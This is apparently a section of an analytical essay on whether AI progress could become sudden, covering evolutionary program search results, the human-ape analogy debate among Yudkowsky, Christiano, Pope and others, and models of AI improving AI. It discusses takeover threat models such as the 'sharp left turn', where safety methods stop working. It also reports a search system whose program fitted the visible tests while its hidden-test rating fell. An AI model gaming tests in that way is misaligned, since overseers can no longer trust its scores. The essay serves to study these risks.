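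Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that elaborate selection adds little. They tested methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of 20 dollars per problem for each method. One method asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best. Another showed the model a random handful of earlier programs that had run without errors, with no preference for good ones. The first did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of the nine problems, and the second on six. Both took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

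These results are more compatible with Google DeepMind's than they seem. When Novikov and colleagues removed evolution, they also removed the model's chance to revise its work after seeing the score. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, separated the two on 40 programming contest problems. They gave every method the same language model and the same amount of text to read and write, worth about four dollars per problem.

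| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Revise one program at a time after each test | 54 | 1,560 |
| Write separate programs and keep the best | 96 | 1,426 |
| Evolve an archive of programs (ShinkaEvolve) | 27 | 1,402 |

Revising a program based on its errors worked better than either trying many programs or breeding new ones from an archive. It is also closest to how a human programmer works. The archive did badly partly because the model had to read several old programs before writing each new one, which used up the budget. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is more favourable to evolution. On one problem of packing circles into a square, a simpler form of evolution needed more than twice as many tests as the full system to reach the same result. But counting tests leaves out how much of the budget longer prompts use, which Xu and colleagues set out to measure.

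In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of such systems. Each run went through 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only four to six steps from the starting program, so most of the work went into programs that did not lead to the winner. About 30 per cent of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The models most often adjusted a number, but larger changes, such as a new overall structure, were more likely to raise the score.

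Knowledge from outside the search can matter more than the search itself. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that reads scientific papers before suggesting changes. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, evolution with only the model's own knowledge raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 and then stalled. With the papers, the score reached 0.815. Gideoni and colleagues found an even larger effect from restating a mathematical problem. AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 on the original version. With the new formulation, all three methods they compared reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

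Something similar happened with very large matrices (grids of numbers). The work of multiplying two of them grows as a power of their width, and mathematicians have tried for decades to lower that power. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) described using AlphaEvolve to tune a program that calculates an upper limit on the power. The limit was still about 2.37. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, far below what tuning the old method could have reached. In November it published an AI-generated proof that the power can go no lower. Andreas Maier recounts both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

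### A radio that nobody designed

So far, thought has mostly improved on selection, but in electronics selection has sometimes found something that designers would have missed. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes how, around 2000, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex tried to use artificial evolution to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular pulse. A program tested random connections, kept those whose output looked most like a regular pulse, and varied them again. After many generations, the circuit produced a steady signal, but the researchers could find no oscillator in it.

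Bird and Layzell were trying to evolve an oscillator, but the circuit that evolved was in effect a radio receiver. It picked up and amplified faint radio waves from the internal clocks of other computers in the room. It had not been given an antenna, but the metal tracks on the circuit board acted as one.

An earlier Sussex experiment gives a better idea of the number of trials. In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. He used 50 circuits per generation for about 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests. Each test took five seconds, so the run lasted about two weeks. An engineer with ordinary parts could have designed a working circuit in an afternoon. But Thompson limited the evolved circuits to 100 of the chip's cells and gave them no clock, which engineers would normally use to time the tones. The final circuit relied on physical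 details of that chip, and some of the cells it needed had no wired connection to the rest.

Human designers treat a transistor as a switch and ignore its stray interactions with its surroundings. This makes circuits easy to plan, lets the same design work on any chip, and saves an enormous number of trials, but it also rules out designs that depend on those interactions. Selection can find such designs because it does not make this simplification, though they may work only where they evolved. Bird and Layzell's radio, for example, would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers.

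Programs can fail in the same way. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, ShinkaEvolve improved its score on the visible tests for one contest problem, but its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. Selection had favoured a program that fitted the visible tests rather than the problem. Unusual designs can still be valuable when the test is strict. According to Google DeepMind's 2026 account, AlphaEvolve produced a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that engineers built it into the company's next generation of AI chips.

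### What each test costs

Thinking reduces the number of trials needed, so the time it saves depends on how long each trial takes. Suppose selection needs 1,000 successive trials to solve a problem and a knowledgeable designer needs ten. In the work on very large matrices, each test took about five hours. At that rate, 1,000 trials take about 208 days and ten take about two, so a designer who thinks for a week first still finishes months earlier. With Thompson's five-second tests, 1,000 trials take only 83 minutes, so a designer who thinks for two hours first finishes later than selection does.

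Running tests in parallel narrows the gap, because a laboratory or data centre can try hundreds of variants in the time it takes to try one. But parallel testing does not help when each step depends on the result of the last. Novikov and colleagues note that slow tests limit how many successive changes AlphaEvolve can make, even if the computing power is available.

The cases therefore give no single figure for how much faster intelligence is. Where people have timed it, a language model combined with selection was a few dozen times faster than engineers, not counting preparation. In the enzyme work, better design cut the rounds of evolution from 16 or 17 to two or none. Some contests between programs showed no advantage for the more sophisticated method. Only the ESM3 comparison, which measures drift, comes near the "millions of years" in Yudkowsky's argument.

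The gap between engineering and natural selection in the wild is certainly much larger than a factor of a few dozen, but thought doesn't account for all of it. Chemists get much of the gain just by breeding from the best enzyme. Good predictions further reduce the number of rounds, but they cannot shorten the rounds that remain, and some tests, such as drug trials, take years.

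## Whether the human rise predicts a sudden rise in AI

The protein and programming contests show how fast AI can search when people give it a narrow problem and a way to score its answers. Premise 4 starts from the broader claim that AI could repeat and extend the advantage people have over natural selection. As far as anyone knows, human minds are the only ones that have become far more capable than the rest, so both sides in this dispute keep returning to the comparison between humans and other apes.

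### Six million years and a bigger brain

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor perhaps six million years ago. At 25 years a generation, that is 240,000 generations, fewer than Nilsson and Pelger estimated an eye would take to evolve. In that time the brain in the human line grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a web page accompanying their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress how little else changed. Both brains have the same main parts, and people have no extra engineering module that explains the Moon landings. Yet chimpanzees still live in a few African forests, while people move about twenty-five times as much rock and soil as the world's rivers. If a modest change to a brain made so much difference, a modest change to an AI system might too.

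The Skeptic in *Surprised by Brains* reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with the talking apes, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The Believer guesses that learning might compound over a long childhood, or that thinking might have a critical threshold, but admits that the causes are hard to untangle. Yudkowsky was also cautious when writing in his own voice. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as saying in 2008 that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence.

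Yudkowsky and Soares explain thresholds with a nuclear pile. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split more atoms. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 990 in the next round, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand rounds. If every 1,000 produce 1,010 instead, the million grows to about 21 billion. The second pile needs only a little more uranium than the first, and its neutrons work in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* that someone comparing primate brains from the outside would have struggled to say which would lead to a Moon landing.

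Size alone does not seem to be the threshold for AI. By Yudkowsky and Soares's count, which relies on an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's language models grew from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 four years later. This 1,200-fold growth equals five to six successive enlargements, each as large as the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's. The models got much better, but no single enlargement made a model differ from its predecessor as much as people differ from chimpanzees. This is rough evidence at best, because an adjustable number in a program is not the same as a brain cell.

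### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply in a 2018 blog post. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes it at length and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. Christiano argues that chimpanzees evolved to succeed as chimpanzees, not to do science or build up technology. The skills a chimpanzee needs overlap only slightly with the ones that gave humans their advantage. Selection had never pushed chimpanzees toward those human skills, so easy improvements remained, and it would be no surprise if a few simple changes made a chimpanzee much better at learning from others.

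Christiano adds that selection favours what helps an animal's own offspring, and that an animal that passes on what it knows barely benefits, even if its group benefits enormously. Conditions can change so that selection favours something it did not favour before.

Christiano thinks the human leap looks sudden for the same kind of reason that a pianist's progress on the organ can. After twenty years at the piano, she may learn to play the organ well within months. A graph of her organ playing alone would show a leap from nothing to near mastery, although her musicianship has hardly changed. Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise without such a leap, because developers want useful systems from the start and check for usefulness all the time.

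Christiano does not expect AI to rise slowly in the ordinary sense. He calls the arrival of powerful AI slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Ngo notes that even Christiano's "slow" version is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

Christiano also made a point about how far the human case can move anyone's opinion, which is easier to follow as a formula. Let "threshold" mean that minds in general have a point at which small improvements bring vast gains. Then

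odds of a threshold after seeing the human jump = odds before × P(jump if there is a threshold) ÷ P(jump if there is none)

Most of the disagreement about apes is over how probable the human jump would be without a threshold. If Christiano's story has an even chance of being right, that probability is at least one half, because his story produces a jump without any threshold. The human record can then at most double the odds of a threshold, so someone who started at 20 per cent should end up no higher than 33 per cent.

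Yudkowsky answered in a live commentary on the post, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that people are aiming for general ability and natural selection was not, so the curve for AI should look at least somewhat different. But he said it was an argument from ignorance to claim that, because circumstances have changed, we should go back to assuming that progress is smooth. He thought we could learn something about minds themselves from the human case. Selection adds genes slowly, and the genes it added to our ancestors had to help them chip flint and outwit one another. Yet the resulting brain could also handle the chemistry, metallurgy and physics of a nuclear power station. He concluded that there must be some way to gain many abilities at once by changing a mind only a little.

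That point seems right, and Christiano's reply does not refute it. But the point shows only that such a route exists, not that developers will find it suddenly. If they test for general ability at every step, they may find a crude version first and start using it.

Yudkowsky doubts that crude versions of a technology achieve much. He points out that no chimpanzee has flown a spaceship even a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that no other ape can drive with even ten times the human accident rate. He also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2016, which added few new ideas to existing technology but played far better than expected from the trend. These examples refute the rule that 95 per cent of the technology brings at least 10 per cent of the effect, but we can't infer from them how often the rule fails.

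### Whether developers would miss something simple

Ngo tested Christiano's argument by asking whether simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He gave the first question a 50 per cent chance of a yes and the second 30 per cent, but warned that both are hard to define precisely. Christiano's argument needs a yes to both, so it has a 15 per cent chance of holding in full if the answers are independent. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast rise, because he thought the reasoning was speculative and covered only a small part of what matters.

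To answer the first question, Ngo asked why no other animal has a culture like ours. He gave a 45 per cent probability to the explanation that best fits Christiano's view, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. Language, for example, is useless without a listener, and a listener needs some protection against lies. But Ngo was uneasy with this explanation because chimpanzees and other animals do help one another. Helping could begin among relatives and spread from there, so he found it odd that a useful early form of culture had not spread the same way.

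He gave 40 per cent to the idea that culture is not much use until an animal is already close to human in memory, reasoning and social skill. This would produce a jump even if selection had favoured culture all along. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy a skill. If each learner copies it correctly with probability p, the skill lasts on average for

1 ÷ (1 − p)

links in the chain, counting the learner who gets it wrong. At 90 per cent accuracy that is 10 links, at 95 per cent it is 20, and at 99 per cent it is 100. An ape that gets steadily better at copying would see almost no benefit for a long time and then a very large one. The remaining 15 per cent went to the possibility that cultural skills are simply too complicated for an animal without the others.

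The second question is whether people could miss a large improvement for years. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, the field dismissed the approach that now dominates it. Ngo also doubts that anyone would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees without having seen an example. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, concedes in *Foom and doom 1* (2025) that big breakthroughs in very profitable technologies could rarely have been made years earlier. He does find a few ideas that people missed for a long time, including wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat. Neither is a close match for AI, where many well-paid people are looking for such improvements.

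Ngo's better argument is that AI is an unusual technology. People choose the general design and the training method, and an automatic process then sets the billions of numbers that determine the system's behaviour. Ability therefore depends on computing power as well as insight, and whether a late discovery causes a jump depends on how the two combine. If ability is insight plus computing, an idea worth 10 units matters a lot when computing contributes 1 unit but little when it contributes 1,000, so late discoveries cause no jumps. If ability is insight multiplied by computing, an idea that doubles the total adds 1 unit when the total is 1 and 1,000 units when the total is 1,000, so the longer developers overlook it, the bigger the jump when they find it. Ngo guessed that AI was moving from the first situation to the second, but said he was very uncertain.

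Developers also can't always select for what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and its other abilities were by-products. Ngo thinks people may reach general intelligence this way, training systems on whatever is easy to measure and hoping the skills carry over. This weakens the main point of Christiano's contrast, because even if companies choose which models to sell by their usefulness, the training process may reward something else, and abilities can then appear in AI much as they did in apes.

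Christiano still gave a sudden rise about a one-third chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate.

### Knowledge that died with its owner

Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that people should drop the comparison between the human rise and AI altogether. "Sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for the point when an AI system's abilities suddenly broaden and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope's essay won first prize in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy.

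Pope compares evolution, which adjusts genes once per generation, with the learning an animal does throughout its life. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, which he considers a conservative guess, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, until humans began to pass knowledge down. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn outlives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

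This figure depends on treating one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. If each surviving adjustment is worth one bit, culture gains 120,000 bits per generation, which is 120,000 times Worden's limit of about one bit but only 200 times the 600 bits allowed by Hledík and colleagues' bound. Perreault measured pots and arrowheads and found that culture changed about six times as fast as animals over a thousand years, though he was measuring change rather than learning. Pope's broader point would hold even if the number were much smaller. Our ancestors were losing a very large amount of what they learned, and when they found a way to keep some of it, progress sped up without any sudden improvement in the brain.

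He argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. They put most of their computing into one large model, rather than training millions of small models, deleting each one and slightly adjusting the next batch. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each one also uses far more computing than the last. If each used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used one tenth, plus one hundredth, and so on, of what the latest one used, or about 11 per cent. Recovering all of that past effort would help the developer, but not enough to start a new era in AI.

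Researchers have tried training methods that nest one learning process inside another, as learning within a lifetime is nested inside evolution. Pope mentions one in which the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance.

Jan Kulveit objected that nobody understands the human case well enough to rule out a parallel. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a 2025 overview of the dispute, his main point is that people disagree about the decisive human innovation, which might have been symbolic language, accurate imitation or new forms of social life. Kulveit also pointed out that animals do pass on what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and monkeys have many brain cells that respond both when they perform an action and when they watch it. If passing on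 learning between generations were enough, other species should have risen in the same way.

Pope's argument can account for chimpanzees learning from each other with a small change. A young chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts by watching its mother ends up knowing about as much as she did, and so will its own young. Human knowledge grows because each generation passes on more than it received. But this doesn't explain why only one species got past the point where knowledge grows, and that point seems rather like a threshold.

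The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He sees no reason why a jump should need a billionfold imbalance, since it might be enough for the faster process to be better at the task. He also rejects Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, he argues, everyone would have counted that as evidence for gradual progress in AI, so its rapid rise must be some evidence for a sudden jump.

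Pope answered using the two probabilities in the formula above. He thinks the waste was large enough to make the human jump almost certain whether or not minds have general thresholds, so seeing the jump doesn't change how likely such thresholds are.

Mowshowitz and Pope can both be nearly right. Suppose a jump had a 99 per cent chance if general thresholds exist and a 90 per cent chance if they don't, and that someone starts with a 50 per cent belief in thresholds. Seeing the jump raises that belief to 52 per cent, while seeing no jump would have cut it to 9 per cent. On these numbers the human record is evidence for thresholds, as Mowshowitz argues, but it is so weak that Pope is right to give it little weight. Kulveit gives reason to doubt Pope's explanation of the jump, and anyone who therefore puts the chance of a jump without thresholds below 90 per cent should move further towards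 believing in them.

### Reasoning models and lasting memory

Much of this disagreement comes from people comparing different things. Byrnes distinguishes an outer process, which searches for a design, from an inner process, which the design carries out. In human history, natural selection was the outer process and a brain learning over a lifetime was the inner one. A comparison can be about either process or about the effects on the world, and a similarity in one of these may tell us nothing about the others. The original argument from apes concerns effects, since it starts from what people and chimpanzees have achieved. Christiano's reply concerns the outer process and what it rewards. Pope's reply concerns the imbalance between the two processes.

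AI also fits this scheme in more than one way. The outer process could be researchers trying out designs, and the inner one training. Or the outer process could be training, and the inner one whatever a trained model does as it works on a problem. Pope complains that people who lose the argument on one reading switch to the other, and he thinks the argument fails on both.

The second reading has become more plausible since Pope wrote. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Suppose a model writes 50,000 words before anything scores its answer. If each word counts as one step, the model takes 50,000 steps of thinking for each correction, which is a lot but still only a 20,000th of Pope's billion. Training can also reward or penalise the working itself, whereas natural selection has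 no access to what an animal saw or thought. And the model starts its next problem with everything training has taught it, while a newborn ape has none of its mother's memories.

In 2023 Byrnes raised a different worry. He said that people can work out new mathematics alone with pen and paper, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, could improve for days by playing against itself. Language models of the time could not improve this way, so someone might find a way to make them do it and cause a jump in ability. AI can now do some of this in mathematics. The AI-generated proofs about matrix multiplication went well beyond what people already knew, and developers can use proof-checking software to reward a model without new human examples.

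Pope's case is weaker on lasting memory. A model can work out something new in one conversation and lose it by the next unless someone saves notes for it. Even notes may not be enough. A comment on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* compares them to handing a schoolchild the raw lab notebooks of a million graduate students, whereas in science people first turn notebooks into papers, textbooks and problem sets. Pope's comparison with earlier models counts only the computing used to train them. It omits the thinking that copies of a model do for users after its release, most of which teaches the model nothing. That looks more like the apes' problem than he allows, and an efficient way to keep the lessons might bring a sudden gain. But developers know about the problem and would find partial solutions useful, so Christiano would expect a series of improvements.

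### Smooth curves and sudden effects

AI progress so far looks smooth or sudden depending on what one measures. The research organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and If Anyone Builds It accepts that this length has grown roughly exponentially for several years. Reasoning models arrived during that period without causing a sudden jump in the curve. This is better evidence about AI than anything we know about apes, and it favours Christiano and Pope.

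Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a smooth curve can hide a jump in what people notice. AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol shocked the world, even though researchers could afterwards graph a steady improvement in Go programs. Researchers can likewise show that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was only modestly better than its competitors, yet AI became useful in a new way. Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what is plotted, even for older technologies. The efficiency of the best available lamp has risen fairly steadily, but a graph of LEDs alone starts late and rises steeply.

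People can soften such jumps by filling in for whatever an AI system does badly. Ngo notes that an animal has to do everything for itself to survive, so a missing skill can make its other skills worthless. A program that can do 80 per cent of an accountant's job is useful straight away if an accountant does the rest. This may be the best reason to expect AI's economic effects to come more gradually than those of human intelligence did, though it becomes weaker as systems do whole jobs alone.

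Economic figures would not settle the argument with Yudkowsky. In 2021 he expected world output to stay on trend until an AI system brought everything to an abrupt end, because he thought regulation and habit would keep weaker systems from changing the economy much. A long run of ordinary growth therefore fits his view as well as the view that nothing unusual is coming. Christiano's forecast is easier to test because it requires world output to double over a four-year period before the most dramatic changes, and no such doubling has happened yet.

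Yudkowsky and Soares think suddenness affects only how soon people need to act. They think superhuman AI would be disastrous even if it came slowly. On thresholds, they worry that people will wait until AI matches them at everything before responding, which might leave very little time.

### Who gets to share an improvement

Humans left chimpanzees behind partly because chimpanzees had no way to copy them. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson pointed out that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so an improvement to the brains of human ancestors could spread only as those ancestors multiplied and spread. Ideas, however, leak to other people, so inventors rarely keep a large lead for long. Hanson asked Yudkowsky what would stop innovations from leaking among AI systems and their developers.

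Leakage between projects is a good reason not to fear that one will pull far ahead of all the others. Boudry and Friederich similarly observed that AI companies borrow improvements from their rivals. But leakage depends on how much developers keep secret, and one with a large enough lead may decide to publish nothing.

This argument is a weaker reply to the fear that AI in general will outpace people. Yudkowsky answered that the important improvements would be to the workings of the AI's own mind. Other AI systems might be able to adopt them, but a person cannot install a better brain region or faster nerve cells. Another commenter made the same distinction between innovations that spread from AI to AI and those that reach humans. The species barrier is a fairly good comparison here, since people would be left out even if AI systems traded many improvements with each other.

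Hanson also asked why an AI system with better ideas would not simply trade with everyone else. Commenters replied that trade is worthwhile only while the other party's work is worth more than the resources it uses. In the dialogue, the Believer makes the same point about chimpanzees, arguing that teaching them would take more than they could give back.

Yudkowsky claimed less for his ape dialogue than many of his readers did. When a commenter asked whether the comparison could help predict how AI would treat people, he replied that AIs are not like humans and will not arrive the way human intelligence did. He meant the dialogue mainly to counter what he called absurdity bias, the habit of dismissing a prediction because it sounds ridiculous. He added that he was choosing his analogies carefully, using knowledge that the analogies themselves do not contain. To check his choice, readers therefore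 have to look at how AI systems learn and improve.

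## Whether AI that improves AI would keep speeding up

AI companies already use their AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next ones. The second half of premise 4 is that this will make progress faster and faster, because each better system is also a better researcher. But people and machines tend to find the easy improvements first, so a better researcher may face harder problems. Writers argued for years about which effect would be stronger, and useful measurements only began to appear in 2026.

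### Improvers that their products hardly changed

Yudkowsky separates the object level, the things being improved, from the meta level, the process that improves them. For most of the history of life, cats and butterflies were on the object level and natural selection was on the meta level. Each new adaptation made others possible, as flowers did for bees, but a better flower does not improve mutation or inheritance. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* compares selection to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Yudkowsky calls selection protected because the organisms it acts on do not rewrite it.

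The protection was never complete, because DNA, cells and sexual reproduction all arose by selection and then changed how selection worked. Such changes can have large effects, as sex did in MacKay's model, but they are so rare that biologists organise whole histories of life around them.

Human thought has worked in a similar way. Discoveries lead to more discoveries, but they all come from much the same brain. People have invented ways to think better, such as writing and the experimental method, but Yudkowsky considers their effect on the brain shallow. The person who first worked out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, still had a brain that often broke the rule. Telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas would not make it a scientist, because its brain could not use the method.

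An AI that could rewrite its own program could improve every part of it, including the parts that search for improvements, though its chips and the laws of physics would stay the same. Yudkowsky regards this ability as a break with everything since the first molecule that copied itself.

Today's language models help engineers change the training code, and the company then trains a successor, so the improver changes once per model, over months, rather than redesigning itself as it works. Humans, as improvers, have also been less constant than Yudkowsky suggests. There are far more people than in 1800, and they have more schooling and can use computers. Humanity's research effort has therefore grown enormously without any change to what he calls the protected level.

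### Results against effort

Yudkowsky uses the protected level to argue against common forecasts that extend graphs of biological or economic progress over time past the arrival of self-improving AI. He would instead plot results against the optimisation that went into them. He thinks graphs against time worked well enough as long as the underlying process making the improvements ran at a steady rate.

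Suppose 12 engineers are making a program more efficient. Doubling its efficiency takes 12 person-years of work, doubling it again takes 24, and the third doubling takes 48. The three doublings take the engineers one year, two years and four years, so their progress slows down.

Now suppose the program does the engineering itself, and works twice as fast each time its quality doubles. It does 12 units of work in the first year, 24 in the second and 48 in the third, so each doubling takes exactly one year. A given amount of work produces the same improvement as it did for the engineers, but progress is now exponential instead of slowing. Extending the engineers' graph would therefore badly underestimate the program's progress.

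By the same reasoning, an AI too weak to improve itself would gain nothing from trying, and a self-improving AI would slow down if each doubling took four times as much work as the one before. Yudkowsky answered this worry by arguing that selection pressure on our ancestors was roughly constant, and that each gain in intelligence did not seem to need exponentially more time. This is weak evidence about programming because it concerns how apes respond to selection.

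### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson did plot history against time, and his forecast was also dramatic. He looked for long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called growth modes, and estimated the doubling time in each. By his figures, the human population doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and gathering. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Farming sped growth up about 250-fold, and industry sped it up about another 60-fold.

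Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. In 2008, Hanson estimated a week to a month. At one doubling a month, the world economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He expected the faster growth to begin within the coming century or so, and thought software copies of human brains were the most likely cause.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machines could make the world change very quickly. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, with many firms trading and copying one another, and then to settle into a new steady rate. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself faster and faster and get far ahead of everyone else.

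Hanson objected mainly to the method. He argued that anyone can invent an abstraction that fits a few past events, so a new one should prove useful on familiar cases, where there is plenty of data to catch mistakes, before we rely on it for something as unfamiliar as superhuman AI. Nobody had tested "optimisation power" or "protected levels", whereas economists had tested their ideas about growth on many firms and countries.

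The objection is a good one, and history gives it some support. Yudkowsky treats writing as one of the rare inventions that improved thinking itself, yet it appeared about 5,000 years ago, in the middle of the farming era, where Hanson sees no change of growth mode. Growth also sped up about 15,000-fold between the hunting and industrial eras while the brain stayed the same, so changes outside the protected level can evidently have huge effects.

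But Hanson bases his forecast for the next growth mode on two jumps, and his figures for early humans on rough population estimates. Yudkowsky replied that a past record is a good guide only to new cases with the same causes. We also cannot predict from the growth modes whether a particular invention, such as AI that does AI research, will start the next one. For that we need to know how much work each improvement takes.

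### The condition for acceleration

The example of the engineers is one case of a general rule. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles once:

quality ∝ (cumulative research)^r

Quality here usually means efficiency, or how little computing power a program needs to reach a given result. To double quality, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If AI does the research and its speed rises in line with its quality, it also gets through that work twice as fast. Therefore

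time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

The self-improving program had an r of exactly 1, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 8.5 and 6.0 months with an r of 2, or 16.2 and 21.7 months with an r of 0.7.

If r stayed at 2, doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. Some lines of improvement have a known limit, as OpenAI's November proof showed for methods of multiplying very large matrices.

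Nor does an r below 1 mean that little happens. At 0.7, software still becomes eight times better in just over four years.

Over a period of steady growth, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of research, both on a logarithmic scale. If software becomes three times as efficient while cumulative research doubles, r is about 1.6. If research triples in that time, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is about 0.8. The value of r therefore depends heavily on how fast research effort has grown, which is hard to measure. Counting staff leaves out how good they are and how many experiments they can run.

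Researchers at the non-profit Epoch AI have estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for programs that recognise images. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated it at around 1.2 for AI software in general, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, successive doublings would take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, a fairly gentle acceleration. The second doubling would take 34 months at 0.4 and about seven at 3.6, so progress could either slow down or speed up.

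### Experiments need chips

The rule so far assumes that AI can do research by thinking alone. But researchers test an idea by training models with it, which takes a lot of computing power, and better software does not produce more chips. According to The Decoder, even Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes full self-improvement as a situation where only computing power limits progress.

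Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two inputs:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45

With the same chips, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 45 times as fast. In the doubling rule, the speed of research is then multiplied by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, each time the software doubles in quality, instead of by 2. The value of r needed for acceleration rises from 1 to about 1.8.

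| r | Months per doubling if all research input grows with quality | Months per doubling if only labour does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16.2, 21.7 | 12, 22.1, 40.6 |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 12, 14.6, 17.8 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0 | 12, 11.6, 11.2 |

If r is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, holding experimental computing fixed turns a gentle acceleration into a slowdown. The comparison is rough, because r in the table counts labour and computing together as research, and published estimates do not all define it that way. A company could restore the faster times by doubling its experimental computing whenever its software doubled in quality. With an r of 2, it would have to double its computing in 12 months, then in 8.5, then in 6. Whether it could do so depends on how quickly people can build chips and power stations.

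Chips may be less of a limit for two reasons. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A better researcher may also waste fewer runs on bad ideas. But some improvements can only be seen in very large models, and the largest models keep growing, so testing those improvements takes more and more computing.

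In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace computing in AI research. In their main analysis, it could do so readily. If that is right, a huge supply of AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. But when they measured computing by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, labour could hardly replace it at all, which would leave most of those researchers waiting for computing time. Four companies are too few to show which result is closer to the truth.

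### What Anthropic's figures measure

Most of the direct evidence on AI's contribution to AI research comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters article, gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March and reports that Claude also collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

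That is a very fast rise in the share of work that Claude leads, but it doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would take 74 per cent as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if people spend time checking its work. The measure also doesn't show whether researchers are waiting for computing power. And Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models, which may judge another model's contribution differently than a person would.

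Counting code has a similar problem. Thomas Kwa of METR looked at what growth in Anthropic's code output implies for research, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter on his analysis considers engineers who spend half their time coding and half on other work that they cannot skip or speed up. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double their output of useful code. A larger rise in code output would mean that AI had sped up the other work too, or that the extra code was worth less.

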